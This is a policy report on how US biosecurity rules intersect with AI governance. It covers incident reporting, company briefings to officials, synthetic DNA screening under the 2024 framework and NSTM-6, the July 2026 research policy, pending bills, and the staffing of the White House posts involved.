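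Michael is also building a system for companies to report incidents. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The biological misuse cases that Anthropic disclosed in September would not fit neatly into the named categories, because some of the requests looked harmless enough to pass the filters. "Other problems" could include such cases, but companies would need to know that the government wanted reports of a worrying grant application as well as a hacked server.

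### Summits and briefings

Companies also talk to biosecurity officials without going through CAISI. In the summer of 2025, as its models approached its "High" threshold for biology, OpenAI briefed the administration. That July it invited more than 50 government experts to its San Francisco headquarters to discuss how its systems could help with biological defence. By the end of that month, the NSC biodefence staff had shrunk to one part-time employee. The government still had plenty of specialists in its departments, and for a couple of days OpenAI did some of the work of bringing them together that the White House normally does.

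By August 2026, OpenAI had held another series of briefings on biological risks, this time with the White House and half a dozen agencies. The only public account comes from one anonymous person who spoke to The Washington Post, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Post disclosed that it has a content partnership with OpenAI. Around the same time, the White House was starting its own initiative on biological risks.

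Briefings can give months of warning to officials who would never take part in a technical test, but the company chooses what to show. When CAISI tests a model, government experts can choose the questions and may discover a problem that the company hadn't noticed or hadn't wanted to discuss.

### AI for biological defence

OpenAI also hopes to give officials Rosalind, a version of GPT for biological defence. Strict filters can make an ordinary chatbot frustrating for defenders, who need to ask many of the same questions as attackers. For example, someone designing a vaccine wants to know which mutations would let a virus escape the vaccine, but there is good reason to block that question when a stranger asks it.

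The obvious solution is to give more capable versions to people whose identity and purpose the company has checked. According to Owens, Anthropic does something similar by withholding protein design and other research biology from general users of its most capable model. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that attached to 14 different targets, an early step in making some drugs, though the company had an incentive to publicize the abilities it was restricting. The weak point of this approach is the check on customers, since the resellers in Anthropic's misuse cases sold people access under someone else's name.

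A former health official who led Operation Warp Speed, the programme that quickly produced COVID-19 vaccines, is involved in using AI at the Pentagon to speed up new defences. Part of this work is analysing billions of small changes to antibodies, the proteins that the immune system uses to recognize a germ, to see how to respond to new forms of the coronavirus. Each position in an antibody can hold any of 20 building blocks, so trying every combination at just seven positions gives 1.28 billion versions. No laboratory could make them all, but a model can rank them and pick a few hundred to test, which could save months at the start of an outbreak.

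A RAND report cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer concludes that attackers have a significant advantage because they can keep trying, while a single failure by the defenders could be catastrophic. AI may reduce that advantage, but only if it speeds up testing and manufacturing as well as design. The RAND report that Guerra led treats preparedness itself as a deterrent, on the theory that an attack is less tempting if the target can contain it.

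Trump proposed a more ambitious use of AI in September 2025. He told the United Nations General Assembly that the US would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, with an AI system to verify that countries were complying. The treaty has never had inspectors, so this would be a big change if it worked. Trump didn't explain how the system would work. It might compare a country's scientific papers, equipment purchases, satellite images and disease reports, and flag inconsistencies. But a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same tanks, so someone would probably still have to visit the site. Other governments would also have to believe accusations based on an American model.

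### Why officials rely on the companies

OpenAI has warned the government about the biological dangers of its models, supplied much of the evidence for them and offered a product that could help. This is understandable, since the company has the models, the computers and many of the people who understand them. Similarly, Anthropic could find its misuse cases only because it could see its customers' conversations. But officials who depend on a company for both the warning and the remedy may find it hard to judge whether the danger is as great as the company believes, or whether its product is the best response. A company can also benefit from stressing the danger when it sells a defensive tool, or from playing it down when it wants to release a model on time.

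Kupor defends the administration's approach by arguing that AI moves too fast for fixed rules. He told Curi that the worst mistake would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build regulation on it. The biological threshold in Biden's 2023 order lends his argument some support, since it may never have triggered a report. His argument is weaker against a law that required testing but let CAISI decide what to test, because CAISI could change its questions every month.

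Officials also think audits and board committees have more force than they appear to. Kupor and others told Curi that both carry severe consequences under securities law. If an auditor tells the board that a biological filter doesn't work and the company keeps telling investors that it does, shareholders can sue and regulators can investigate.

However, securities law mostly punishes companies for misleading investors, and a company can avoid that by being frank about its risks. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. Investors who bought shares after reading that would struggle to claim they had been misled about the danger. Securities law also offers little to most people who would fall ill in a pandemic, because they don't own shares in AI companies.

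Panjabi argues that voluntary safeguards aren't enough and that the government needs clear triggers for action before a crisis. His team had set one for bird flu in 2023. For AI, the trigger might be cleared testers finding that a model can get a novice past a particular step in making a pathogen. The company would then wait until a second test shows that its safeguards block that help. CAISI and the companies may have agreed on something like this in private, but their published material covers only access to the models, not what either side would do about an alarming result.

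## How did rules on synthetic DNA and risky research become AI policy?

In 2006 a panel of government advisers proposed requiring federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen their orders. The White House wrote that rule in 2024 and replaced it with a stronger one in November 2026. Concern about AI was a major reason the government finally acted. Biden called for the 2024 rule in his executive order on AI, and Trump's officials included screening in their AI Action Plan of July 2025. Rules on dangerous experiments have been slower to address AI. A July 2026 policy cuts off federal money for the riskiest experiments, but it mostly exempts work that scientists do entirely on computers.

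### Why officials want to check DNA orders

An AI model that designs a virus produces a genetic sequence as text, which can't infect anyone until somebody turns it into a molecule. Laboratories often do this by ordering the DNA from a company that Synthesizes it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that AI now touches nearly every step of developing a biological weapon, but that researchers still see synthesis as the key place to catch misuse.

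A company can check a DNA order without knowing whether the design came from an American chatbot, a model downloaded from China or a textbook. This is a large part of screening's appeal to officials, who can't block the release of an American model and have even less influence over foreign ones.

Screening DNA orders can't catch everything, because someone who steals a germ from a freezer doesn't need to order DNA. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, points out that scientists can also alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*. Gronvall supports screening but would also spend more on vaccines and hospitals, which help in any pandemic, natural or not.

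### Two decades of voluntary checks

In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook University announced that they had made working poliovirus from its published sequence and commercially available DNA. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, said they meant it as a warning that terrorists could make a biological weapon "without needing the real thing". According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), the result didn't surprise specialists, because the underlying method was about twenty years old, but it changed the policy debate.

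A few companies had started screening DNA orders on their own. Blue Heron Biotech, one of the earliest, agreed after the 2001 anthrax letters to try software that compared orders with the sequences of listed germs and toxins. If the software found a match, a person looked into it.

In an early attempt to help, Congress passed a law in 2004 that made it a crime, with a minimum sentence of 25 years, to synthesize the smallpox virus without permission. But the law defined the virus by its similarity to the smallpox genome, and that definition arguably included the related virus in the smallpox vaccine. DNA companies worried that they could commit a serious felony by filling an ordinary order.

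In June 2006 a *Guardian* reporter showed how little DNA suppliers checked orders by using an invented company name to have a short, deliberately harmless piece of smallpox DNA sent to a house in London. That summer seven companies formed a consortium, partly to get sensible rules in place before something went wrong. They worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but the consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

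In its report that December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity called for common screening standards, customer checks and a link to federal funding. Officials chose voluntary guidance, which was easier to update than a law and didn't require a new regulator. The health department published it in 2010. It was the first guidance of its kind from any national government, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, and the department didn't revise it until 2023.

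The price of DNA kept falling, but companies that voluntarily screened orders still had to pay experts to investigate matches. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheaper system in which software would check orders, without human review, against a curated list of worrying sequences that they would keep updating. Critics objected that this would be less effective than what many firms already did, and the two companies withdrew the idea within months. That November they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a shared screening protocol.

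The consortium helped. Mehta and Hopkins write that by 2024 the major companies commonly screened their orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. A customer with bad intentions could still get an order filled by finding one company that didn't check.

### The 2024 framework and the order that interrupted it

OSTP, the White House science office, published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on April 29, 2024, as Biden's AI order required. The announcement presented the framework as AI policy, a way to "manage the risks of AI" while keeping AI's benefits for biology.

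Under the framework, laboratories with federal life-science funding could buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that publicly said they followed it. Those suppliers had to screen sequences, check that customers were legitimate, report suspicious orders and keep records for three years, as Rutgers explained to its researchers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes a plan for suppliers to screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA and RNA) from April 26, 2025, and of at least 50 from October 13, 2026. Suppliers would also have to look for sequences known to make something toxic or infectious, even if they didn't come from a listed germ. This mattered for AI because a newly designed sequence may not closely match anything on a list.

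On May 5, 2025, nine days after the planned start of the first stage, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order mainly addressed risky experiments on pathogens, but it also gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework and strengthen its enforcement. It also asked officials to work on extending screening to laboratories without federal money.

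The order left universities with little guidance on whether the funding requirement still applied. The health department's notice, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said only that agencies would revise or replace the old framework. Epstein and colleagues treat the order as having revoked the requirement. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* describes the framework's status as uncertain. A university could reasonably have kept using screened suppliers, but it had little reason to fear a penalty if it didn't.

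Screening remained part of AI policy while the replacement was pending. The AI Action Plan recommended that federally funded institutions use suppliers with good screening, and that the government enforce this instead of relying on the suppliers' own statements. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, lists the plan and the White House's research budget priorities for 2027 among several policy agendas that included screening. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked OSTP in a letter about AI whether it was considering tighter rules on DNA synthesis and whether it needed more legal authority from Congress.

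The Trump administration released the new policy on November 5, 2026, fifteen months after the deadline. Staff turnover at the White House probably explains some of the delay. The policy is stronger than the one it replaced, but officials could have kept the old requirement in force while they wrote the new policy. It takes full effect in October 2027, a year after screening of orders as short as 50 nucleotides would have begun under Biden's schedule.

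### What happens to an order under the new policy

The *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (NSTM-6) gives several organizations a role in each purchase. For example, a university biologist with a federal grant might want to buy a gene 900 nucleotides long in November 2027 to study a protein in heart muscle.

The biologist has to choose a company from a public list of "Adherent Suppliers". The health department will keep the list in coordination with the Agriculture Department, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The supplier verifies who the customer is. Because the sequence has at least 50 nucleotides, the supplier also has to submit it to a screener verified by NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. The screener checks it for "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.

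Screening shouldn't flag the gene for a heart protein, so the supplier would make and ship it. The supplier would then keep the screening records and its exchanges with the customer for at least eight years. If investigators later found a suspicious organism, they might be able to use those records to trace who had ordered its DNA.

If the screener flags an order, it reports the order directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern it can't resolve. A flagged order may well be legitimate, since vaccine developers often need part of a dangerous virus. NIST is supposed to standardize how and how quickly everyone reports, which will matter if the FBI starts receiving many alerts about vaccine research.

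*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, gives the fullest account of how the two policies differ.

| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers it covers | Laboratories with federal life-science funding | The same |
| Shortest sequence to screen | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
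| Evidence that screening works | The supplier's own statement | NIST's checks on screeners, and test attacks on screeners and suppliers |
| Who reports a suspicious order | The supplier | The screener and the supplier |
| How long suppliers keep records | 3 years | 8 years |
| Machines that make DNA in the laboratory | Conditions on their sale | The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized |

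NIST's test attacks may turn out to be the most important change. Under the old framework, a company could truthfully say it screened its orders while using software that missed most of the dangerous ones. The Microsoft study of AI-altered proteins showed that software can also work well until a new design method appears, so someone has to keep testing it and telling its makers what it missed.

The machines in the table's last row are benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA inside a laboratory. Their owners don't have to send each sequence to a company, so a rule that covered only mail-order DNA would miss them. Under NSTM-6, each job on a machine sold to a federally funded laboratory needs a screener's approval, although the policy allows limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified.

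The penalties fall mainly on the laboratories that buy DNA. A violation can lead to immediate loss of funding and up to five years without new federal money. The policy also ties compliance to payment under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. That law lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, so a university might face lawsuits from its own employees as well as scrutiny from federal auditors.

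One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. If someone at a large university bought a $90 piece of DNA from an unlisted company, the university could in theory lose hundreds of millions of dollars in grants. Agencies would probably hesitate to penalize a careless purchase so severely, but the possibility should persuade universities to block unlisted suppliers in their purchasing systems, which would do more good than punishing people afterwards.

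### Private buyers, old machines and NIST's budget

Biosecurity specialists mostly welcomed the policy. According to Wang, Drew Endy of Stanford told *Science* that going from voluntary to verified screening was real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also praised the policy, although he questioned the 50-nucleotide cutoff and found some key wording unclear.

The most serious objection is that private companies, individuals and privately funded laboratories are exempt, so they can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. *A risk-based framework* cites an estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. NTI points out that the policy's stated hope is for a system that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but that nothing in the policy makes that happen.

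Someone planning an attack is unlikely to buy the DNA with a federal grant. (It is possible, since the FBI traced the 2001 anthrax letters to a scientist at an Army laboratory.) The policy will therefore stop people outside federally funded research mainly if suppliers choose to screen all their customers. Many suppliers that sell to universities probably will, because screening everyone is simpler than sorting customers by funding source. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and it can charge less than a competitor that does. NSTM-6 acknowledges in its preamble that responsible companies have had to compete with firms that skip the safeguards.

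Older machines are another gap. Gronvall notes that the benchtop rule applies only to new synthesizers, so the many already in laboratories can stay in use without the new controls. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, but doesn't require it. The gap should shrink as laboratories replace their equipment, though that could take years. Monrad and colleagues (2026), who work for Sentinel Bio, a funder of projects in this field, write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

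NIST may also lack the money to do its part. It has to write the standards, verify the screeners, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and organize the test attacks while the policy phases in over 340 days. NTI notes that the policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy is not certain the money will arrive. If NIST is late, suppliers won't have verified screeners to use, and the White House may have to choose between postponing the rule and leaving laboratories with no supplier to buy from. Esvelt also expects a great deal of extra work for universities' biosafety officers.

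Gronvall also complains that the policy applies only in the United States. American rules can still influence foreign companies, because any supplier that wants federally funded American customers has to comply. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and that rules for the whole US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. NSTM-6 covers only part of that market, so its influence abroad will be smaller. The European Union is considering a law that would cover every company selling synthetic DNA there, with fines of up to 5 percent of global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

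New technology could make even a well-run screening system less effective. Monrad and colleagues call NSTM-6 "a big step", but write that advances in the past six months, including AI agents that can work through long tasks, mean many current screening methods may need further patches. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Its staff, who have promoted screening for years, also say they would give it a lower priority if it stopped working well enough. That possibility is a good reason for NIST to test screeners often. NSTM-6 calls for a review at least every four years, which is very slow compared with the progress of AI models.

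### The research policy of July 2026

Trump's 2025 order also called for new rules on experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous. OSTP approved them on July 20, 2026. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that they replace a 2024 policy on two overlapping kinds of research: research that somebody could misuse and research on pathogens that might cause a pandemic.

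The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and "international research of concern". In the first, scientists give a germ new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily, at great risk to society. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that some research, such as international work without proper oversight, is too risky to pursue, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

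Before the government funds a project, everyone responsible for it, including the researchers, their institution and the funding agency, has to review the work and attest that it doesn't belong to a banned category. An independent outside body will also review potentially dangerous research and make its work visible to the public. The administration argues that the old rules were complicated and subjective, and that the public will trust science more if somebody is clearly accountable. ASPR stresses that the policy doesn't prohibit scientists from developing vaccines and other medical defences.

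Many scientists doubt that the rules are any clearer. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford, says officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). His criticism carries some weight because he has long argued for stricter controls on this kind of research. Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill" on infectious-disease research in general. Its wording doesn't prove that intention, but a vague ban can discourage legitimate work even if that isn't the aim.

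Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a flu virus could become resistant to a drug that hospitals rely on. The answer would help doctors prepare, but the scientists might have to produce a resistant virus to get it. ASPR describes the banned research as work that poses the highest risks "without commensurate benefits", so whether this project is allowed depends on how much benefit a reviewer expects. One university might attest that it is allowed, while another might refuse because a wrong guess could cost it a lot of money.

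### Why computer work is mostly exempt

The research policy mostly exempts work done only on a computer. A federally funded team could therefore train a model to predict how mutations change a virus without going through the reviews that a laboratory experiment would need. The rules would apply if the team wanted to make and test one of the mutated viruses.

One justification for not reviewing every biological model is that a prediction can't infect anyone, which is also the reasoning behind DNA screening. Predictions are also often wrong. Most of the virus genomes that the Stanford and Arc Institute team designed with AI didn't work when the team built them. The administration also wants scientists to use much more AI. It launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up American research with AI and other new technologies, and reviewing every model would hinder that effort.

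The argument against the exemption is that files are easy to copy. A laboratory can destroy a dangerous virus, but it can't recall a model or dataset that thousands of people have downloaded. The research policy also doesn't cover people who work in another country or without federal money, and one of them may be the person who builds the design. DNA screening doesn't currently cover everybody. If it did, the exemption would be easier to defend, because screening would apply at the next step, when someone tries to build the design.

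For AI, the policy relies on monitoring. OSTP is to lead a group that follows how AI is changing biology and its risks. This could help officials notice when a computer model becomes reliable enough to need the same review as an experiment. Biden's 2024 memorandum, which Trump rescinded about six weeks before the research policy came out, had asked for written guidance on research done on computers. A monitoring group can respond to new evidence faster than officials can revise a fixed rule, but monitoring alone doesn't give universities guidance to follow.

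### The open letter and the bills in Congress

On June 3, 2026, while the screening policy was still overdue, scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials published an open letter calling for a law to require screening and recordkeeping for synthetic DNA, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The signers included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, and leaders of American companies that make DNA, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organize the letter.

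AI companies have an interest in this request because screening puts the cost and the legal duty on another industry, and makes their models less dangerous without limiting what the models can do. The letter is more persuasive because DNA companies, which would have to do the screening, also signed it. They stand to gain too, because a law would impose the same costs on cheaper rivals that don't screen. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large firms can afford compliance more easily than small ones, and recommend public NIST standards and a competitive market in screening services so that small suppliers don't have to build their own systems.

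Christine Wormuth, one of the signatories, argued in a piece for NTI that screening shouldn't be the only safeguard. She also favours "managed access", in which people must show a legitimate need before using the riskiest tools. That would put some of the burden back on AI developers.

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on January 29, 2026. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. Two Democrats had proposed mandatory screening in 2023, and other bills would have directed NIST to develop technical standards.

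S. 3741 would cover every supplier that sells to US customers, whoever pays for the research. It would set up audits and test attacks to check that suppliers comply, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion piece in favour of the bill. It would also order a review of the government's biosecurity powers to simplify oversight. That could help address the weaknesses the Department of Homeland Security found in 2024 in the existing rules.

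The House bill, H.R. 10197, came seven months later, on August 31. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) describes it as a bill to improve the security of DNA and RNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", and records that the House sent it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. The bill also has sponsors from both parties. The reference to foreign commerce might allow rules on exports as well as domestic sales, which would matter if an American company shipped DNA to a country with no screening rules.

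NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to combine them. Its preferred version would apply to suppliers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines that sell to US or foreign customers. The Commerce Department would write binding rules within a year and review them every two years, while NIST would test screeners, including against sequences designed with AI. A two-year review suits a fast-changing technology better than the four-year review in NSTM-6. Commerce could also change the details without asking Congress to amend the law, which would help avoid the problem with the 2004 smallpox law, where Congress wrote a biological definition into the statute and left it there.

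A law would also be harder to undo. The 2024 framework lost its force when a new president signed one order, and a future president could revise NSTM-6 just as easily. At the state level, California has had a law on its public universities' DNA purchases since 2022, and legislators there and in New York have introduced broader bills.

Neither federal bill had passed when NTI published its recommendations on November 12, and NTI was already aiming for early in the next Congress. If the bills don't pass before that Congress begins in January 2027, they will expire and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. They will also have competition, since Sherwood-Randall and colleagues' appendix of proposals on biosecurity and AI is fifteen pages long. Sponsors could instead try to attach the text to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In December 2025 that bill included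 the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal purchases of equipment and services from foreign biotechnology companies that the government considers a security risk. The act doesn't require anyone to screen DNA orders.

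## Which posts and people connect biosecurity to AI policy?

No single federal official is in charge of both biosecurity and AI. The few biosecurity specialists in the White House spend most of their time on outbreaks, and the larger group working on AI has focused mainly on hacking in 2026. Work on the two subjects overlaps most regularly at OSTP, which writes rules on both, and at CAISI, which tests models. In August 2026 the White House also tried to connect them through its cyber office.

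### The posts

These officials don't publish their calendars, so the last column below is an inference from their duties and from press reports.

| Post | Named holder | What a week probably involves |
|---|---|---|
| NSC director of bioresponse | Rachel Idowu, appointed July 2026 | Comparing outbreak reports from the CDC and the State Department, and pressing departments for decisions |
| NSC technology and cyber staff | None; Marco Rubio is acting national security adviser | Reviewing drafts of AI policies for the armed forces and intelligence agencies |
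| OPPR director | Sara Brenner from July 2026; unclear since November 30 | Calls with health agencies about outbreaks and vaccines |
| OSTP director and staff | Michael Kratsios | Negotiating the wording of research and DNA-screening rules, and following how AI changes biology |
| National cyber director | Sean Cairncross | Technical meetings about AI models, and checking that agencies are securing their networks |
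| CAISI's biology testers | None | Writing questions, putting them to new models and discussing the answers with companies and national laboratories |
| Energy Department under secretary for science | Darío Gil | Running the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to research |
| Pentagon chief technology officer | Emil Michael | Military research, plus the White House task force on AI |
| Homeland security's Science and Technology Directorate | None | Working out how to detect unfamiliar germs |

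Idowu and Brenner both arrived during a large Ebola outbreak. Bryon Cohen, a former adviser to OPPR, told NOTUS that they "only have so much time in the day", and another former official expected them to be very selective about what they took on. Responding to a deadly outbreak would usually take priority over questions about future AI models.

OSTP's staff most clearly work on both subjects. Besides the DNA-screening and research policies, the AI Action Plan gave them the job of bringing government and industry together on DNA orders, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. The aim was to let suppliers share information about customers who look fraudulent or malicious, because someone whom one company turns away can otherwise order from another. This is slow work for a small staff because it means persuading competitors to exchange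 customer data, and the companies' lawyers will probably raise concerns.

CAISI's testers are probably the only people in government whose main job is to measure what AI can do in biology, but the June 2026 order on advanced AI gave them only a minor role. The most detailed public guide to the order is *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* by Horizon, a nonprofit that places technical experts in government. According to the guide, the order only requires other agencies to consult NIST, CAISI's parent institute. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", partly based on a classified test of their hacking abilities.

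A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at redesigning viruses might therefore fall outside the order's arrangements for early access. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements with the companies, which is a good reason to keep those agreements even if other agencies take over the cyber testing.

Horizon's guide has sections on the Treasury, the Pentagon and the personnel office but none on the health department. Horizon attributes this selection to which abilities AI developed first. In April, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had previously had little involvement in AI policy, became one of the most active figures in it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, expects biology to have a "Mythos moment" soon. Horizon notes that many people doubt this, but says offices with experience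 of biological incidents would probably become more prominent if it happened.

The Energy Department could also take on more. In mid-2025, when CAISI's future was uncertain, Kratsios suggested that the department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies might evaluate whether AI helps people make biological and other unconventional weapons. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) describes Gil as "quietly leading" Trump's push on science and technology. But the weapons laboratories, which have the secure buildings and the weapons specialists, belong to the department's nuclear security arm, not Gil's science office. A biological test might need both offices, so someone would have to coordinate them.

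The Department of Homeland Security no longer has the office that wrote the 2024 report on AI and weapons. The department's main AI role now belongs to its cyber agency, CISA. According to Horizon, CISA has lost about a third of its staff in a year and is on its third acting director. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was absent even from the AI task force that Trump announced in October. The department's biological specialists work mostly on detection.

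Export-control staff at the Commerce Department may also come to connect biosecurity to AI policy. They already license shipments of certain pathogens and laboratory equipment, and in June 2026 the department used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. If it does that again because of a model's biological abilities, the same staff will have to understand both biology and AI.

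### The August 2026 initiative

In August 2026 Politico reported that the White House was launching a new initiative on biological risks. The initiative involved the White House cybersecurity office and "a top official" at the health department, according to the Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The article doesn't name the official, list other members or describe a mandate. The White House doesn't seem to have published a charter for the initiative or announced any results.

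It would help to know who the health official was, because different officials would lead the initiative with different ideas of the problem. The head of ASPR could bring in the people who run the national stockpile and buy vaccines. The director of NIH could change the conditions on research grants. Brenner, who was on loan from the department at the time, had OPPR's legal duties but no staff.

No public evidence connects the initiative to the companies' later accord with Trump, which mentions biosecurity, or to the new DNA-screening policy, which came out in November. The initiative might have influenced either, but OSTP had been working on the screening policy for more than a year before August.

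The AI task force may also have absorbed the initiative. Geller reports that Trump said the task force would "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups. Cairncross isn't one of its four leaders. At its first meeting, the task force asked outside advisers for a report on risks including biosecurity, which suggests that the August effort hadn't already produced an assessment everyone was willing to use.

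There were practical reasons to put biology in a cyber office, odd as the placement is. The Office of the National Cyber Director had been working on AI security since at least February, when Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework* (2026) reported that Cairncross was preparing a framework "hand-in-glove" with OSTP. Horizon says the office also reportedly led much of the drafting of the June order. The office had a few dozen staff, while OPPR and the NSC had one biosecurity specialist each. It also deals with the same companies on both issues, so an official who is already negotiating early access to a model to test its hacking abilities can raise biological risks in the same meeting.

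Cairncross also had influence. Politico (2026) reported in May that he got the AI assignment because Trump and chief of staff Susie Wiles trusted him and because people saw him as a skilled political operator. Kenneth Bernard, who ran the first White House biodefence office, did the job largely by persuasion, and the president's trust gives a coordinator a big advantage in persuading others.

But Cairncross had little experience in cybersecurity, let alone biology, when he took the cyber job. Before the Senate confirmed him in August 2025, he had been chief operating officer of the Republican National Committee, an adviser to Trump's first chief of staff and head of a foreign aid agency. Lawfare questions whether the office, which Congress created in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy, is suited to risks that span so many fields. It also doubts that the office was really leading the response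 to Mythos.

Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that the office's head of policy, Thomas Lind, was also planning to leave. It also describes a worsening clash between Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, and Bessent's side, which thought Cairncross hadn't acted urgently enough. So two months before the initiative began, the office was short of AI specialists and in a dispute over its existing work.

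Experience with cybersecurity can also mislead officials about biology. Those who have spent a year arranging software patches may expect equally quick fixes for biological dangers, but a vaccine takes months at best. The health official was presumably there to explain such differences. Whether that was enough would depend on how many of the department's scientists came too.

### How people get these jobs

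Political appointment is the most visible route. The president or a senior aide picks the appointee, who serves as long as the president wants. Some posts, such as national cyber director, also need the Senate's approval. Appointees can usually get a decision from the people at the top, as Cairncross apparently could. Many don't know the subject in detail and so need specialists under them, who mostly come by other routes.

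In the *Washington Post* article, three former officials recalled that the people doing specialist biosecurity work in 2025 and 2026 included a junior fellow without a security clearance, someone from RAND who worked part-time, two people from the CIA who knew little about biosecurity, and an Air Force doctor who had been a consultant to the White House's medical office.

The CIA staffers and the doctor presumably came on detail, a quick loan from another agency that fills most NSC posts. The two from the CIA would have had clearances and known how to read a report on a foreign weapons programme. That background helps in judging who might want to misuse an AI model, but it helps much less in explaining to a DNA company why it should screen sequences of 50 nucleotides and not 100. The lending agency also decides whom it can spare, and those people aren't always the ones the White House needs.

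The doctor could judge symptoms and treatments. Being an Air Force doctor doesn't rule someone out of this work, since Paul Friedrichs, OPPR's first director, was one too. But Friedrichs had already led the NSC biodefence directorate, so he knew which official in which department could hold up a policy, and consulting for a medical office doesn't teach that.

RAND's part-timer is an example of a different kind of loan. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets universities and many nonprofit organizations, but not companies, lend people to the government, normally for up to two years at a time, and either side can pay. RAND has published some of the main studies of AI and biological weapons, so somebody from there could well have known more about the subject than anyone else in the building. But a part-timer misses meetings, and a White House coordinator's influence depends a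 lot on attending them. It is also awkward that the part-timer's other employer may be writing reports on the policies that the White House is drafting.

A fellowship is often the cheapest way for an office to add staff. An outside organization selects, trains and pays the fellows and helps them find a host. The Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, advertised Horizon's fellowship in August. The fellowship covers AI and biotechnology and can place people in executive branch offices, Congress, national laboratories and think tanks. Free staff are very attractive to an office like OPPR, which never had its own budget.

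The *Post* doesn't say which programme its junior fellow came from. Without a clearance, the fellow could have worked on most of the DNA-screening policy, which mainly required knowledge of science and law. But the fellow couldn't have read intelligence on who was trying to obtain dangerous DNA, or joined classified discussions of a model's test results. Getting a clearance can take months, which is a large part of a one-year fellowship.

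Each of these people had something the White House needed, but the knowledge of biology, the security clearance and the knowledge of government belonged to different people, who came and went. One former official told the *Post* that specialists are there to advise political leaders on "the nuanced tradeoffs" of a choice. One such choice is how short a DNA sequence companies must screen. Lowering the limit catches more attempts to order a virus in pieces, but it also produces more false alarms and costs small suppliers more. Someone has to weigh these effects together and still be in the job six months later when a department reopens the argument.

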